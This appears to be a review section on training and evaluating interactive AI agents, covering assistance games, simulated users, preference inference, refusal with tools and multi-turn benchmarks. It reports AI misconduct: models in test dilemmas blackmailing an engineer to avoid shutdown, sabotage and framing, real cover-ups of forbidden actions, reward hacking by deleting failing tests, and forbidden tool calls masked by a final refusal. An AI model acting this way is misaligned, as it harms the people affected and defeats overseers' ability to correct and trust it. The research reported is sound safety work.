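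Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses its predictions of the target to plan. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game. An assistant doesn't know how the human will respond or how much reward a move will earn. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts the human's next action and the type of block that the target has at each location, as well as which of its own actions look promising and how much reward will follow. The search draws the human's response from the network's prediction and estimates the reward by averaging over possible targets:

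$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^A)=\sum_\theta \hat p(\theta\mid h')\,R(s,a^H,a^A;\theta).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after both players have acted. If the network assigns a 70% probability to the target having stone at a location, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

During training, the computer has access to the true target, so the network can learn to predict it by comparing each guess with the answer instead of having to discover it from noisy rewards. The network also learns to choose the actions that the search ranked highest. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with the simulated human on houses that weren't used in training.

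| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the best repairs | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with its search turned off after training, so the compute-intensive planning doesn't have to continue once the assistant is in use. But a version that couldn't remember earlier steps contributed nothing, as we would expect when the assistant's belief depends on the history.

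Sixteen people then built houses with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, with an expert human, and alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, the person broke one extra block, and it removed the others.

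The comparison with imitation is less impressive than it looks from the ratings, because the imitation assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. The study also had no full RLHF baseline, which matters more for choosing between the two framings. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that standard RLHF would require raters to compare single actions, and over half of an assistant's actions are usually movements. Raters would find it hard to say whether stepping left is better than stepping up. Comparing whole building sessions, as *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* does with whole conversations, might avoid this difficulty, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't try it. Their results show that an assistance game of this size can be solved, but not that the solution works better than preference fitting.

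Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a version for language models, in which each message is an action. Developers would collect descriptions of tasks people might want done and prompt one language model to play a user with one of these tasks. Another model, which also sees the task, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For a coding assistant, developers could hide some of the tests that define the goal, even from the simulated user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs the user wouldn't notice, and it wouldn't be rewarded for persuading the user that faulty code works. This approach assumes that the judge can tell whether a task is complete, which was trivial in Minecraft.

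### Which model of the human?

AssistanceZero was trained only with simulated humans, so the researchers compared eight ways to build one. Two models learned to score well by themselves, one using PPO and the other AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people playing. One of these used recordings of people playing alone, another used recordings of them playing with a human assistant, and the third used both. The last three used piKL, which combines each imitation model with tree search to simulate a human who acts like a person but also plans. The table shows four of the eight models. Its first column of figures gives the typical probability that each model assigned to the next action of a person building alone.

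| Model of the human | Probability given to the person's action | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0005% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 0.1% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 15% | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 14% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two reward-based models build far more efficiently than people do and predict people very poorly. The PPO model is close to the noisily rational human that much of the theory assumes, so its poor result counts against that assumption. Imitation predicts people well, but its small errors accumulate and it builds more slowly than people do. The piKL model does well on both measures. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the piKL models produced the best assistants and the reward-based models the worst.

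An assistant's success also depends on how the user behaves. In the cooking game, Malik and colleagues varied both the simulated human's behaviour and the robot's expectations of it. When the human chose actions to inform the robot, the pair made the right meal over 90% of the time on average across the robot's expectations, even when the human was somewhat noisy. When the human acted as if alone, success fell to about 70% for a rational human and 40% for a noisy one. Designers can choose the robot's expectations but not the user's behaviour, and Milli and Dragan's participants varied in how much they taught.

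### Training with simulated users

Researchers usually simulate a chatbot's user by instructing another language model to play the role. CollabLLM (2025) used such a simulator to train an assistant to collaborate over several turns. This approach is simple and needs no data from people, but the simulated users tend to be too cooperative and to write clear, well-organised messages. Real users withhold information, phrase things confusingly and get frustrated.

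*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by training several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. The set-up is close to Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal. The simulator has a goal, the assistant sees only the conversation, and language models that know the goal score the result. One simulator followed a role-playing prompt. A second started with a real user's opening message, and a third also received a personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth was a model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

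In the main test, 283 people worked on writing tasks for at least five turns, comparing replies from two assistants at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time over the untrained one and 57% of the time over the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

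The role-playing simulator's apparent success during training was misleading. Suh and colleagues showed why by testing each assistant with different simulators and scoring it out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

A developer who tested the assistants only with the role-playing simulator would see almost no difference between them. Suh and colleagues point out that earlier projects, including CollabLLM, trained and evaluated their assistants with the same kind of simulator. But they didn't retrain CollabLLM, so their experiment tests only the simplest version of its approach to simulation.

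Better prompts improved the role-playing simulators, but they still didn't match the fine-tuned one. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, assistants trained with the three role-playing simulators beat the untrained assistant 55%, 60% and 61% of the time, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68%. Using a 32-billion-parameter model as the simulator raised the fine-tuned result to 75% but made no significant difference to role-playing. Writing more fluently doesn't make a stronger language model more like a typical user.

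These results may matter less for the coding agent. WildBench showed no significant difference in mathematics or coding, and the largest gaps were in creative writing, role-play and editing. The human study covered only writing, and its participants chose between replies one turn at a time. It therefore measured which replies people liked during a conversation, not whether they ended up with a better essay.

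Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, found a smaller benefit from realism. Their simulated user writes an assessment of each reply, hidden from the assistant, before it writes its next message. The assessment includes a rating from 1 to 5 that can serve as the assistant's reward, so training doesn't need a separate judge. This cut the computation for a training run by more than half. On real conversations that people had rated, the smallest simulator's ratings correlated with people's at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size.

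The trained assistants, however, were almost equally good. Those trained with the new simulator and its ratings satisfied 41.4% of WildBench's requirements, and those trained with a prompted simulator and its ratings satisfied 40.5%, up from 28.8% before training. The 0.9-point gap is little more than the variation between repeated runs. The scores may be so close because every simulator in this experiment started from a real opening message, which had helped role-playing in the other study. Naous and colleagues didn't test their assistants with people.

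Using the simulated user's rating also gives up part of what Laidlaw and colleagues wanted. Naous and colleagues restrict the private assessments to things a user could notice, which makes them more realistic. But an assistant that hides a bug from the simulated user will get a good rating, whereas a judge with hidden tests would catch the bug.

### Can behaviour reveal what people want?

A simulator could predict a user's every word and click without showing what the user wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same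 policy.

Suppose a developer always accepts the coding agent's edits without reading them. They may care more about speed than correctness and be acting sensibly, they may care about correctness but be careless, or they may even want broken code and be bad at getting it. If all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, more observations won't show which is right. But the agent should skip its checks in the first case and do more of them in the second.

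Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't identify a person's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Any policy $\pi$ is perfectly rational for a reward that gives 1 point for doing whatever $\pi$ does, and perfectly anti-rational for the negative of that reward. It also fits a person who has no preferences and simply follows $\pi$. Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour itself, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be. The true account of a person's values and biases is probably more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them.

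The usual reply is to make such assumptions and try to choose good ones. Experimental psychologists often study situations where they can take people's preferences as known, such as games played for money, and attribute behaviour that doesn't fit those preferences to bias. Participants in the Minecraft study likewise had a blueprint to follow, so when someone placed a block that wasn't in it, the researchers could treat that as a mistake. Chatbot users have no such blueprint. Suh and colleagues had a language model read each WildChat conversation and summarise what the user was trying to achieve, so the goals in those summaries rely on the model's assumptions about people.

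Another approach is to specify the form that mistakes take. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts sensibly on beliefs that a faulty memory has distorted. Someone looking for their phone, for example, may check several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it. In a simulated maze, the person sees an object and must remember it to walk to the matching exit. After observing fewer than 100 steps, the method accurately estimated how quickly the simulated person forgot. An assistant can use that estimate to decide whether a reminder is enough or it should tell the person where to go.

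This shows that we can learn about someone's limitations from their behaviour if we assume enough. But Zhu and colleagues assume that the observer already knows how the maze works, what the person wants and what kind of memory failure to look for. Their method estimates the planner given the reward, while an assistant usually has to work out the reward too.

Asking people what they want only partly avoids the problem, because their answers are also behaviour and could be mistaken. Preference fitting also depends on an assumption of this kind. The Bradley–Terry model treats inconsistent choices as random errors around a fixed reward, and a bias that all raters share would become part of the reward. Developers make that assumption once, when they fit the reward model. An assistant that infers goals during a task applies its assumptions to every action it observes, so a wrong assumption can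 make it increasingly confident in the wrong goal.

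## Does training on single replies carry over to long tasks?

To train an agent in an assistance game, developers need a model of the user, a range of possible goals and a lot of computation. They could avoid most of this if training on single replies already produced an agent that behaves well over hundreds of steps. It might do so by teaching the model a general character. A model that learns to answer thousands of varied questions honestly might also act honestly when it has access to a company's email.

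Such carryover is more plausible in language models, because the text they first learn from already contains both honest advisers and ruthless schemers. A modest number of good replies might only have to bring out one of these characters, not create it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, which sets out how a model should behave. Two models then given the same alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed. So example replies can teach values that go beyond the examples, but they don't fully determine which ones.

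### From giving advice to behaving well

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the hypothesis. Anthropic had earlier found that AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In these tests, the model acts as an autonomous agent with tools, a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

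The researchers then trained copies of that model on different data.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent also reasons about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

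The advice data consisted only of chats in which a user asked about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant used no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. Training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test.

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on these audits. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas.

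The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training. Training on single replies can therefore improve an agent's conduct, but ordinary replies may do little.

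This was also not a strict test of preference fitting, because the model learned by imitating written replies, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same kinds of prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They tried a reward fitted to people's preferences only once, when they used Anthropic's preference model to select good examples from the test-like dilemmas. Training on that selection reduced misconduct even less than the 15% in the table. They think the preference model was a poor guide to how an agent should behave in such a situation. A policy trained against that model could have inherited the same fault.

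### Why the earlier training fell short

When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its data on being helpful and harmless came from chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. They think the model treated the prompts in the fictional dilemmas as the start of a dramatic story and continued them as science fiction would. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which suggests that the model didn't always apply the character it had learned from chats.

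Researchers tried two remedies for this problem that used no agentic tasks. In one set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also modified chat exercises in refusing harmful requests by varying the instructions before the user's message and adding descriptions of tools that were not useful for the request. The model then improved somewhat faster on the agentic test. These results suggest that part of the problem was a narrow range of training contexts, which developers can widen while still training on single exchanges.

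Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update describes a research team's plans, not an experiment, but the team had recently spent much of its effort investigating real misconduct, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several such incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for security tests.

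Chen, Wen and Kirchner report better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Lindsey disagrees with Kutasov and colleagues less than it first appears, because training on cases like the test is an example of poor generalisation. The advice experiment shows that good conduct can carry over from chat to agents, but it doesn't let developers predict which training data will have that effect.

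### The same request in chat and with tools

A simpler test is to give a model the same harmful request once in chat and once with tools that could carry it out. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, did this with eight open-weight models, moving from chat to action in stages. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused.

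| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools available, asked to reply in words | Tools available, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
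| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Every model refused less often once it had tools, even when the instructions asked for a reply in words, and less often still when the instructions asked for action. The columns measure slightly different things, because another model judged the chat replies, while the researchers checked the responses with tools for calls to functions that would carry out the request.

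Rodríguez and colleagues could still read from the models' internal activations that a request was harmful, but when tools were available, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused. Chat training had apparently taught these models to recognise harm with or without tools, but to act on it much more reliably without them.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, traced much of the effect to the format of tool descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of their harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. They measured how well an internal signal associated with refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal scored 0.93 in chat and 0.74 once the prompt included tool descriptions in their usual structured code format. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text raised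 the score to 0.89, while replacing the words with nonsense but keeping the format raised it only to 0.78. Pan and colleagues suggest that this format appears so often in tool-use training that it has become a cue to act.

The proposed remedy is to describe the tools in plain text first and have the model judge whether the request is safe. The model receives the tools in their usual format only if it judges the request safe. Across four models and two benchmarks, this raised the average refusal rate from 24% to 71%. It required no further training, so the models already had at least some of the caution they had failed to show.

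Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five models with tools, using only requests that a model had refused in chat. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of these requests still led to an unsafe action, such as retrieving protected records. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the rate for every model, but never to zero. The researchers had reworded the requests to name particular tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference between chat and tool use.

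Most of these models are much smaller than the leading ones. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study had no separate chat condition, and most of its requests were deliberately manipulative, so the results don't describe ordinary use. In some runs, a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. GPT-5.2 did this in 21% of runs under neutral instructions. A rater who compared only final messages would count each of these runs as a refusal.

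Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But it used no tools in 74% of runs. When the models did use a tool, all six avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of runs. An agent can therefore get a good safety score by doing very little, which wouldn't help the developer with the failing export test.

### Small errors over many steps

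The refusal studies show that a new context can change a model's conduct almost at once. Long tasks add the further worry that errors compound. Suppose the coding agent makes a mistake on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps in familiar situations. If its first mistake leads to a situation unlike any in its training data, and it then gets every later step wrong too, the expected number of bad steps in a task of $T$ steps is

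$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}\quad\text{when }\varepsilon T\text{ is small.}$$

Doubling the length of a short task then roughly quadruples the number of bad steps. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, the figures are as follows.

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one mistake | Bad steps if the agent always recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers |
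|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0 | 37.2 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the agent recovers from mistakes. If it has a 50% chance of recovering at each step after a mistake, a 100-step task contains only about two bad steps. One-shot training gives the agent little practice at recovering, because the prompts rarely contain the results of its own mistakes. In multi-step reinforcement learning, it has to continue from those results. Compounding errors also slowed the models in the previous section that imitated Minecraft players.

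Failed tests can help a coding agent notice technical mistakes, but mistakes of conduct often produce no such signal. If the agent reads a customer's private records while looking for the date format, every test may still pass. Some of these mistakes also can't be undone, even if the agent notices them.

The calculation assumes that each familiar step carries a separate risk. Under the character hypothesis, an agent's conduct depends on a stable character, so its mistakes should cluster in the tasks that the character handles badly. An agent that misjudges 1% of tasks and behaves well throughout the rest fails in 1% of tasks, whether they take 10 steps or 1,000. We can't tell from the refusal studies which assumption is more accurate, because those studies compare settings rather than tasks of different lengths.

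### How developers combine the two

Developers can combine the two kinds of training. Kutasov and colleagues describe Anthropic's training for conduct as having three parts. The model learns first from documents about the constitution, then from carefully written answers to difficult questions, and then from reinforcement learning in varied environments. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as crucial to training, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Much of this training uses single replies or short conversations, and written principles partly replace the raters' comparisons used in the standard recipe.

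Developers also use reinforcement learning that rewards results, including the multi-step agent training described earlier. Kutasov and colleagues note that the leading companies have greatly expanded such training, and they think developers can no longer assume that standard chat data will keep a model behaving well.

The two kinds of training can also conflict. A coding agent that earns reward whenever the tests pass could delete a failing test. This is reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the job. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, but the environments in that experiment taught harmlessness. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, and they say developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with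 the constitution.

*Teaching Claude Why* gives the size of its experimental datasets and says that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. It doesn't disclose the proportions in the training of released models, such as how much of the conduct training now involves long tasks with tools. It also doesn't disclose how the reward for finishing a task compares with the penalty for misconduct along the way. So when a newer Claude model behaves better as an agent, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement carried over from training on single replies and how much came from training on agentic tasks.

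## How should an interactive agent be evaluated?

A developer choosing between two agents can rarely predict from their training how each will behave, so the developer has to test them. One-shot preference fitting and sequential decision-making lead to different tests, which can favour different agents.

### What each framing measures

Under one-shot preference fitting, the usual test is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a person or a language model prefers one system's reply to another's. Developers also test the reward model on human comparisons held out of its training. Its accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it scores the preferred reply higher.

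Under the sequential framing, the tester evaluates the agent over a whole interaction with a user who has a goal. The tester records whether the agent achieved the goal, how many turns it took and how much effort the user had to make. If the agent gives probabilities for what the user might want, the tester can also track how they change during the interaction. Regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible policy, combines success and effort in one number.

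Suppose one coding agent does A immediately and another asks first. As before, 60% of developers want A, and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1.

| Measure | Does A at once | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer its first reply | 60% | 40% |
| Makes the right edit | 60% | 100% |
| Messages from the user | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty when it edits | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |
| Expected total reward | 0.6 | 0.9 |
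| Regret | 0.3 | 0 |

The agent that never asks questions wins when single replies are compared, but it earns less total reward than one that asks. Reward-model accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. A reward model that scores A above the question matches 60% of the held-out verdicts on this pair, while one that scores the question higher matches 40%, so training on the more accurate model produces the worse agent.

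The sequential result depends on the penalty for asking a question, though, and someone has to choose that penalty. The order would flip at any value above 0.4. A tester who counts only task success in effect sets the penalty to zero, and would rate an agent that succeeds after twenty questions as highly as one that succeeds after a single good one.

### Finding out what the user wants

Dai and colleagues turned their POMDP of ambiguous requests into a benchmark that separates identifying a task from doing it. The agent talks to a simulated user until it commits to a task, which it never carries out. Its score depends on whether it identified the right task.

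Each test starts from a fully specified task in an existing benchmark. The task may be to buy a particular product (Shopping-MMLU), produce professional work (GDPVal) or do a job on the command line (Terminal-Bench). A language model rewrites the specification as opening requests at three levels of vagueness. For a toy excavator, the vaguest request is "I need something to keep him busy", and the most concrete describes a small child who loves construction vehicles. The simulated user answers only what the agent asks, in a sentence or two, and another model updates the user's intent after each exchange.

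After every turn, the agent ranks 15 candidate tasks in a separate thread, so the list can't influence the conversation. One candidate is the real task, and the others are close variants, such as products from the same Amazon search or the same programming job with a different dataset. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time. To check that the lists didn't give the answer away, the researchers also had the professional and command-line candidates ranked without any conversation. The real task came first only 3% and 7% of the time, respectively.

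Commitment accuracy is the share of conversations in which the agent ranks the real task first when it commits. A second score gives credit for near misses and subtracts a little for each of the $T$ turns:

$$1.5\,\hat r-0.02\,T,\qquad \hat r=1-\frac{\text{rank}-1}{14}.$$

Ranking the real task second after five turns earns 1.29, which is more than the 1.20 for ranking it first after fifteen.

For five of the models, the researchers could also read the probability $b_c$ that the model gave each candidate $c$. They measured its uncertainty by the normalised entropy

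$$\tilde H=-\frac{\sum_c b_c\log b_c}{\log 15},$$

which is 1 when all 15 candidates seem equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. A model that has narrowed the list to two equally likely candidates has an entropy of 0.26. The fall in entropy from the start of the conversation to the commitment shows how much uncertainty the model thinks it has removed.

The table gives the average commitment accuracy of 14 models.

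| Tasks | Vaguest requests | Intermediate | Most concrete | Best model on the vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22% | 24% | 28% | 54% (Qwen3.5-35B) |
| Professional work | 28% | 39% | 88% | 40% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Command line | 32% | 42% | 78% | 61% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The paper's main figure of 22% to 32% therefore applies only to the vaguest requests. When requests were concrete, the models usually recognised the professional and command-line tasks. Results for shopping barely improved, probably because even a concrete request doesn't name the product, and several of the 15 products might have suited the user equally well.

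Being good at a task didn't ensure that a model could identify it. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the original shopping task, but their average $\hat r$ on the vague version ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. Models also differed in when they stopped talking. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns in all three domains, while Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine.

Longer conversations didn't necessarily help. On vague shopping requests, Qwen3.5-9B reduced its entropy by 0.29, the most of the five models, but found the right product only 16% of the time. GPT-5.4's entropy hardly changed. Entropy reduction measures how much more certain an agent has become, so it is of little use for evaluation without accuracy figures.

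### People against models

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant, using the same simulated user and concrete requests for five products. People found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the median model. The standard errors are 7 points for people and 6 for GLM-5.1, so people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance, but their lead over the median model is clearer. With only five products, the results also depend heavily on which products were chosen. Most models nearly always found the dog treats and never found the travel mug, which people found 18% of the time.

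People did worse than every model, however, on the score that credits near misses, scoring 0.64 against the models' 0.70 to 1.10. Even if everyone had used all 15 turns, a score that low would mean that people who missed the right product ranked it about eleventh on average, which is worse than a random order. They may have picked a favourite and paid little attention to the rest of the list.

The researchers then gave the models the human assistants' conversation transcripts and asked them to rank the products. The median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight models did better than the human assistants. The models could evidently draw the right conclusion from a good conversation, so their weakness was in the questions they asked.

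Training on shopping conversations helped Qwen3.5-9B somewhat. The researchers trained it once to imitate 500 good conversations and once with reinforcement learning that rewarded the final rank. They counted a model as confident when its entropy was below the median.

| Vague shopping requests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment accuracy | 15% | 20% | 24% |
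| Score with credit for near misses | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Wrong and confident | 53% | 31% | 19% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 32% | 50% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing confident mistakes with uncertain ones. That is useful if the agent then asks another question or warns the user, but the trained model still chose the wrong product three times out of four. On the five products from the human study, the two trained versions reached 22.5% and 27.5%.

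These results have important limits. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. They trained only one model, on one kind of task. They checked their simulated user against 75 real shoppers, each looking for something they had bought before, and the three models in this check were right 41% of the time with people and 42% with the simulator. But those shoppers knew what they wanted, so the check provides little evidence about the vaguest requests. GPT-5.4 also took 10 to 12 turns in this check, far more than in the main test, which suggests the conditions differed somewhat.

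The simulator's design also affects the scores. When the researchers fixed the simulated user's intent at the concrete request instead of letting it develop, GPT-5.4's score rose from 1.00 to 1.22. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often they would misunderstand real users.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

An agent must also be able to use what it learns. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one school problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn.

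Across 15 models and six kinds of task, from writing code to summarising documents, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction came one piece at a time. When the models got all the pieces together in a list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models also lost little ability, since their scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and relied too much on their early answers.

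This experiment contains a real case of two systems changing places. The task was to write the commands that carry out a user's request.

| Model | Whole request at once | Request in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 71.0 |

These scores measure correctness and not what raters prefer, but any test that used only complete requests could miss the reversal.

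Reminding the models of earlier messages helped only a little. GPT-4o scored 93 with complete instructions and 59 with instructions in pieces, and repeating all the user's earlier messages at each turn raised the lower score to 65. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that newer models did somewhat better in Laban's tests, with the average loss down to 33% and some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

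The simulated user in these tests eventually supplies every piece, whether or not the model asks for it. A model that never asks a question can still get full marks, so the test complements Dai and colleagues' benchmark but can't replace it. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse, because real users don't always supply everything. On the other hand, few people give out their requirements one fact at a time. That may matter less than it seems, since the two models tested with coarser splits got lost even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

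### Testing the whole job

Other benchmarks require the agent to complete the task as well. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer, uses tools to change a database and has to follow the company's policies. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state.

Scoring individual steps would make an agent look much better than scoring whole tasks. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on simple games in which a program could work out the best moves at every step. In some long games, over 60% of a model's moves were optimal, yet it almost never completed the task. These games had no user, and one of them allowed no recovery from a wrong move.

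A single run also gives little evidence of reliability. *τ-bench* therefore introduced pass^k. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a later test of voice agents, defines it as the probability that all $k$ runs of a task succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the others, so its pass^4 is 80%. The other has an 80% chance of success in each run of every task, so its pass^4 is $0.8^4$, or 41%. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

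The successors to τ-bench are harder. In τ²-bench, the customer also has tools, and *DuplexWorld* reports that success fell by 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone. *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice*, from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, introduced τ³-bench, which adds spoken conversations and tasks that require searching through documents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 37% on the banking tasks in Sierra's tests. Artificial Analysis has since ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Voice agents have improved faster. Sierra's *τ-Voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

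When an agent fails one of these tests, the result doesn't show whether it misunderstood the request or did the work badly. Dai and colleagues criticize benchmarks such as Ambig-SWE for this reason. Ambig-SWE gives agents software problems with important details missing and measures whether they complete the task. In the export test, a wrong edit could mean that the agent guessed the wrong format or that it wrote a faulty function, and those failures need different remedies.

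Most of these benchmarks also assume that users know what they want but haven't said it. *ACCORD* (2026) has 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios in which some preferences are flexible, some are impossible to meet, and some arise only when the agent mentions something relevant. For example, a traveller may not think about luggage until the agent offers a flight that includes it. Of the five models tested, the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios.

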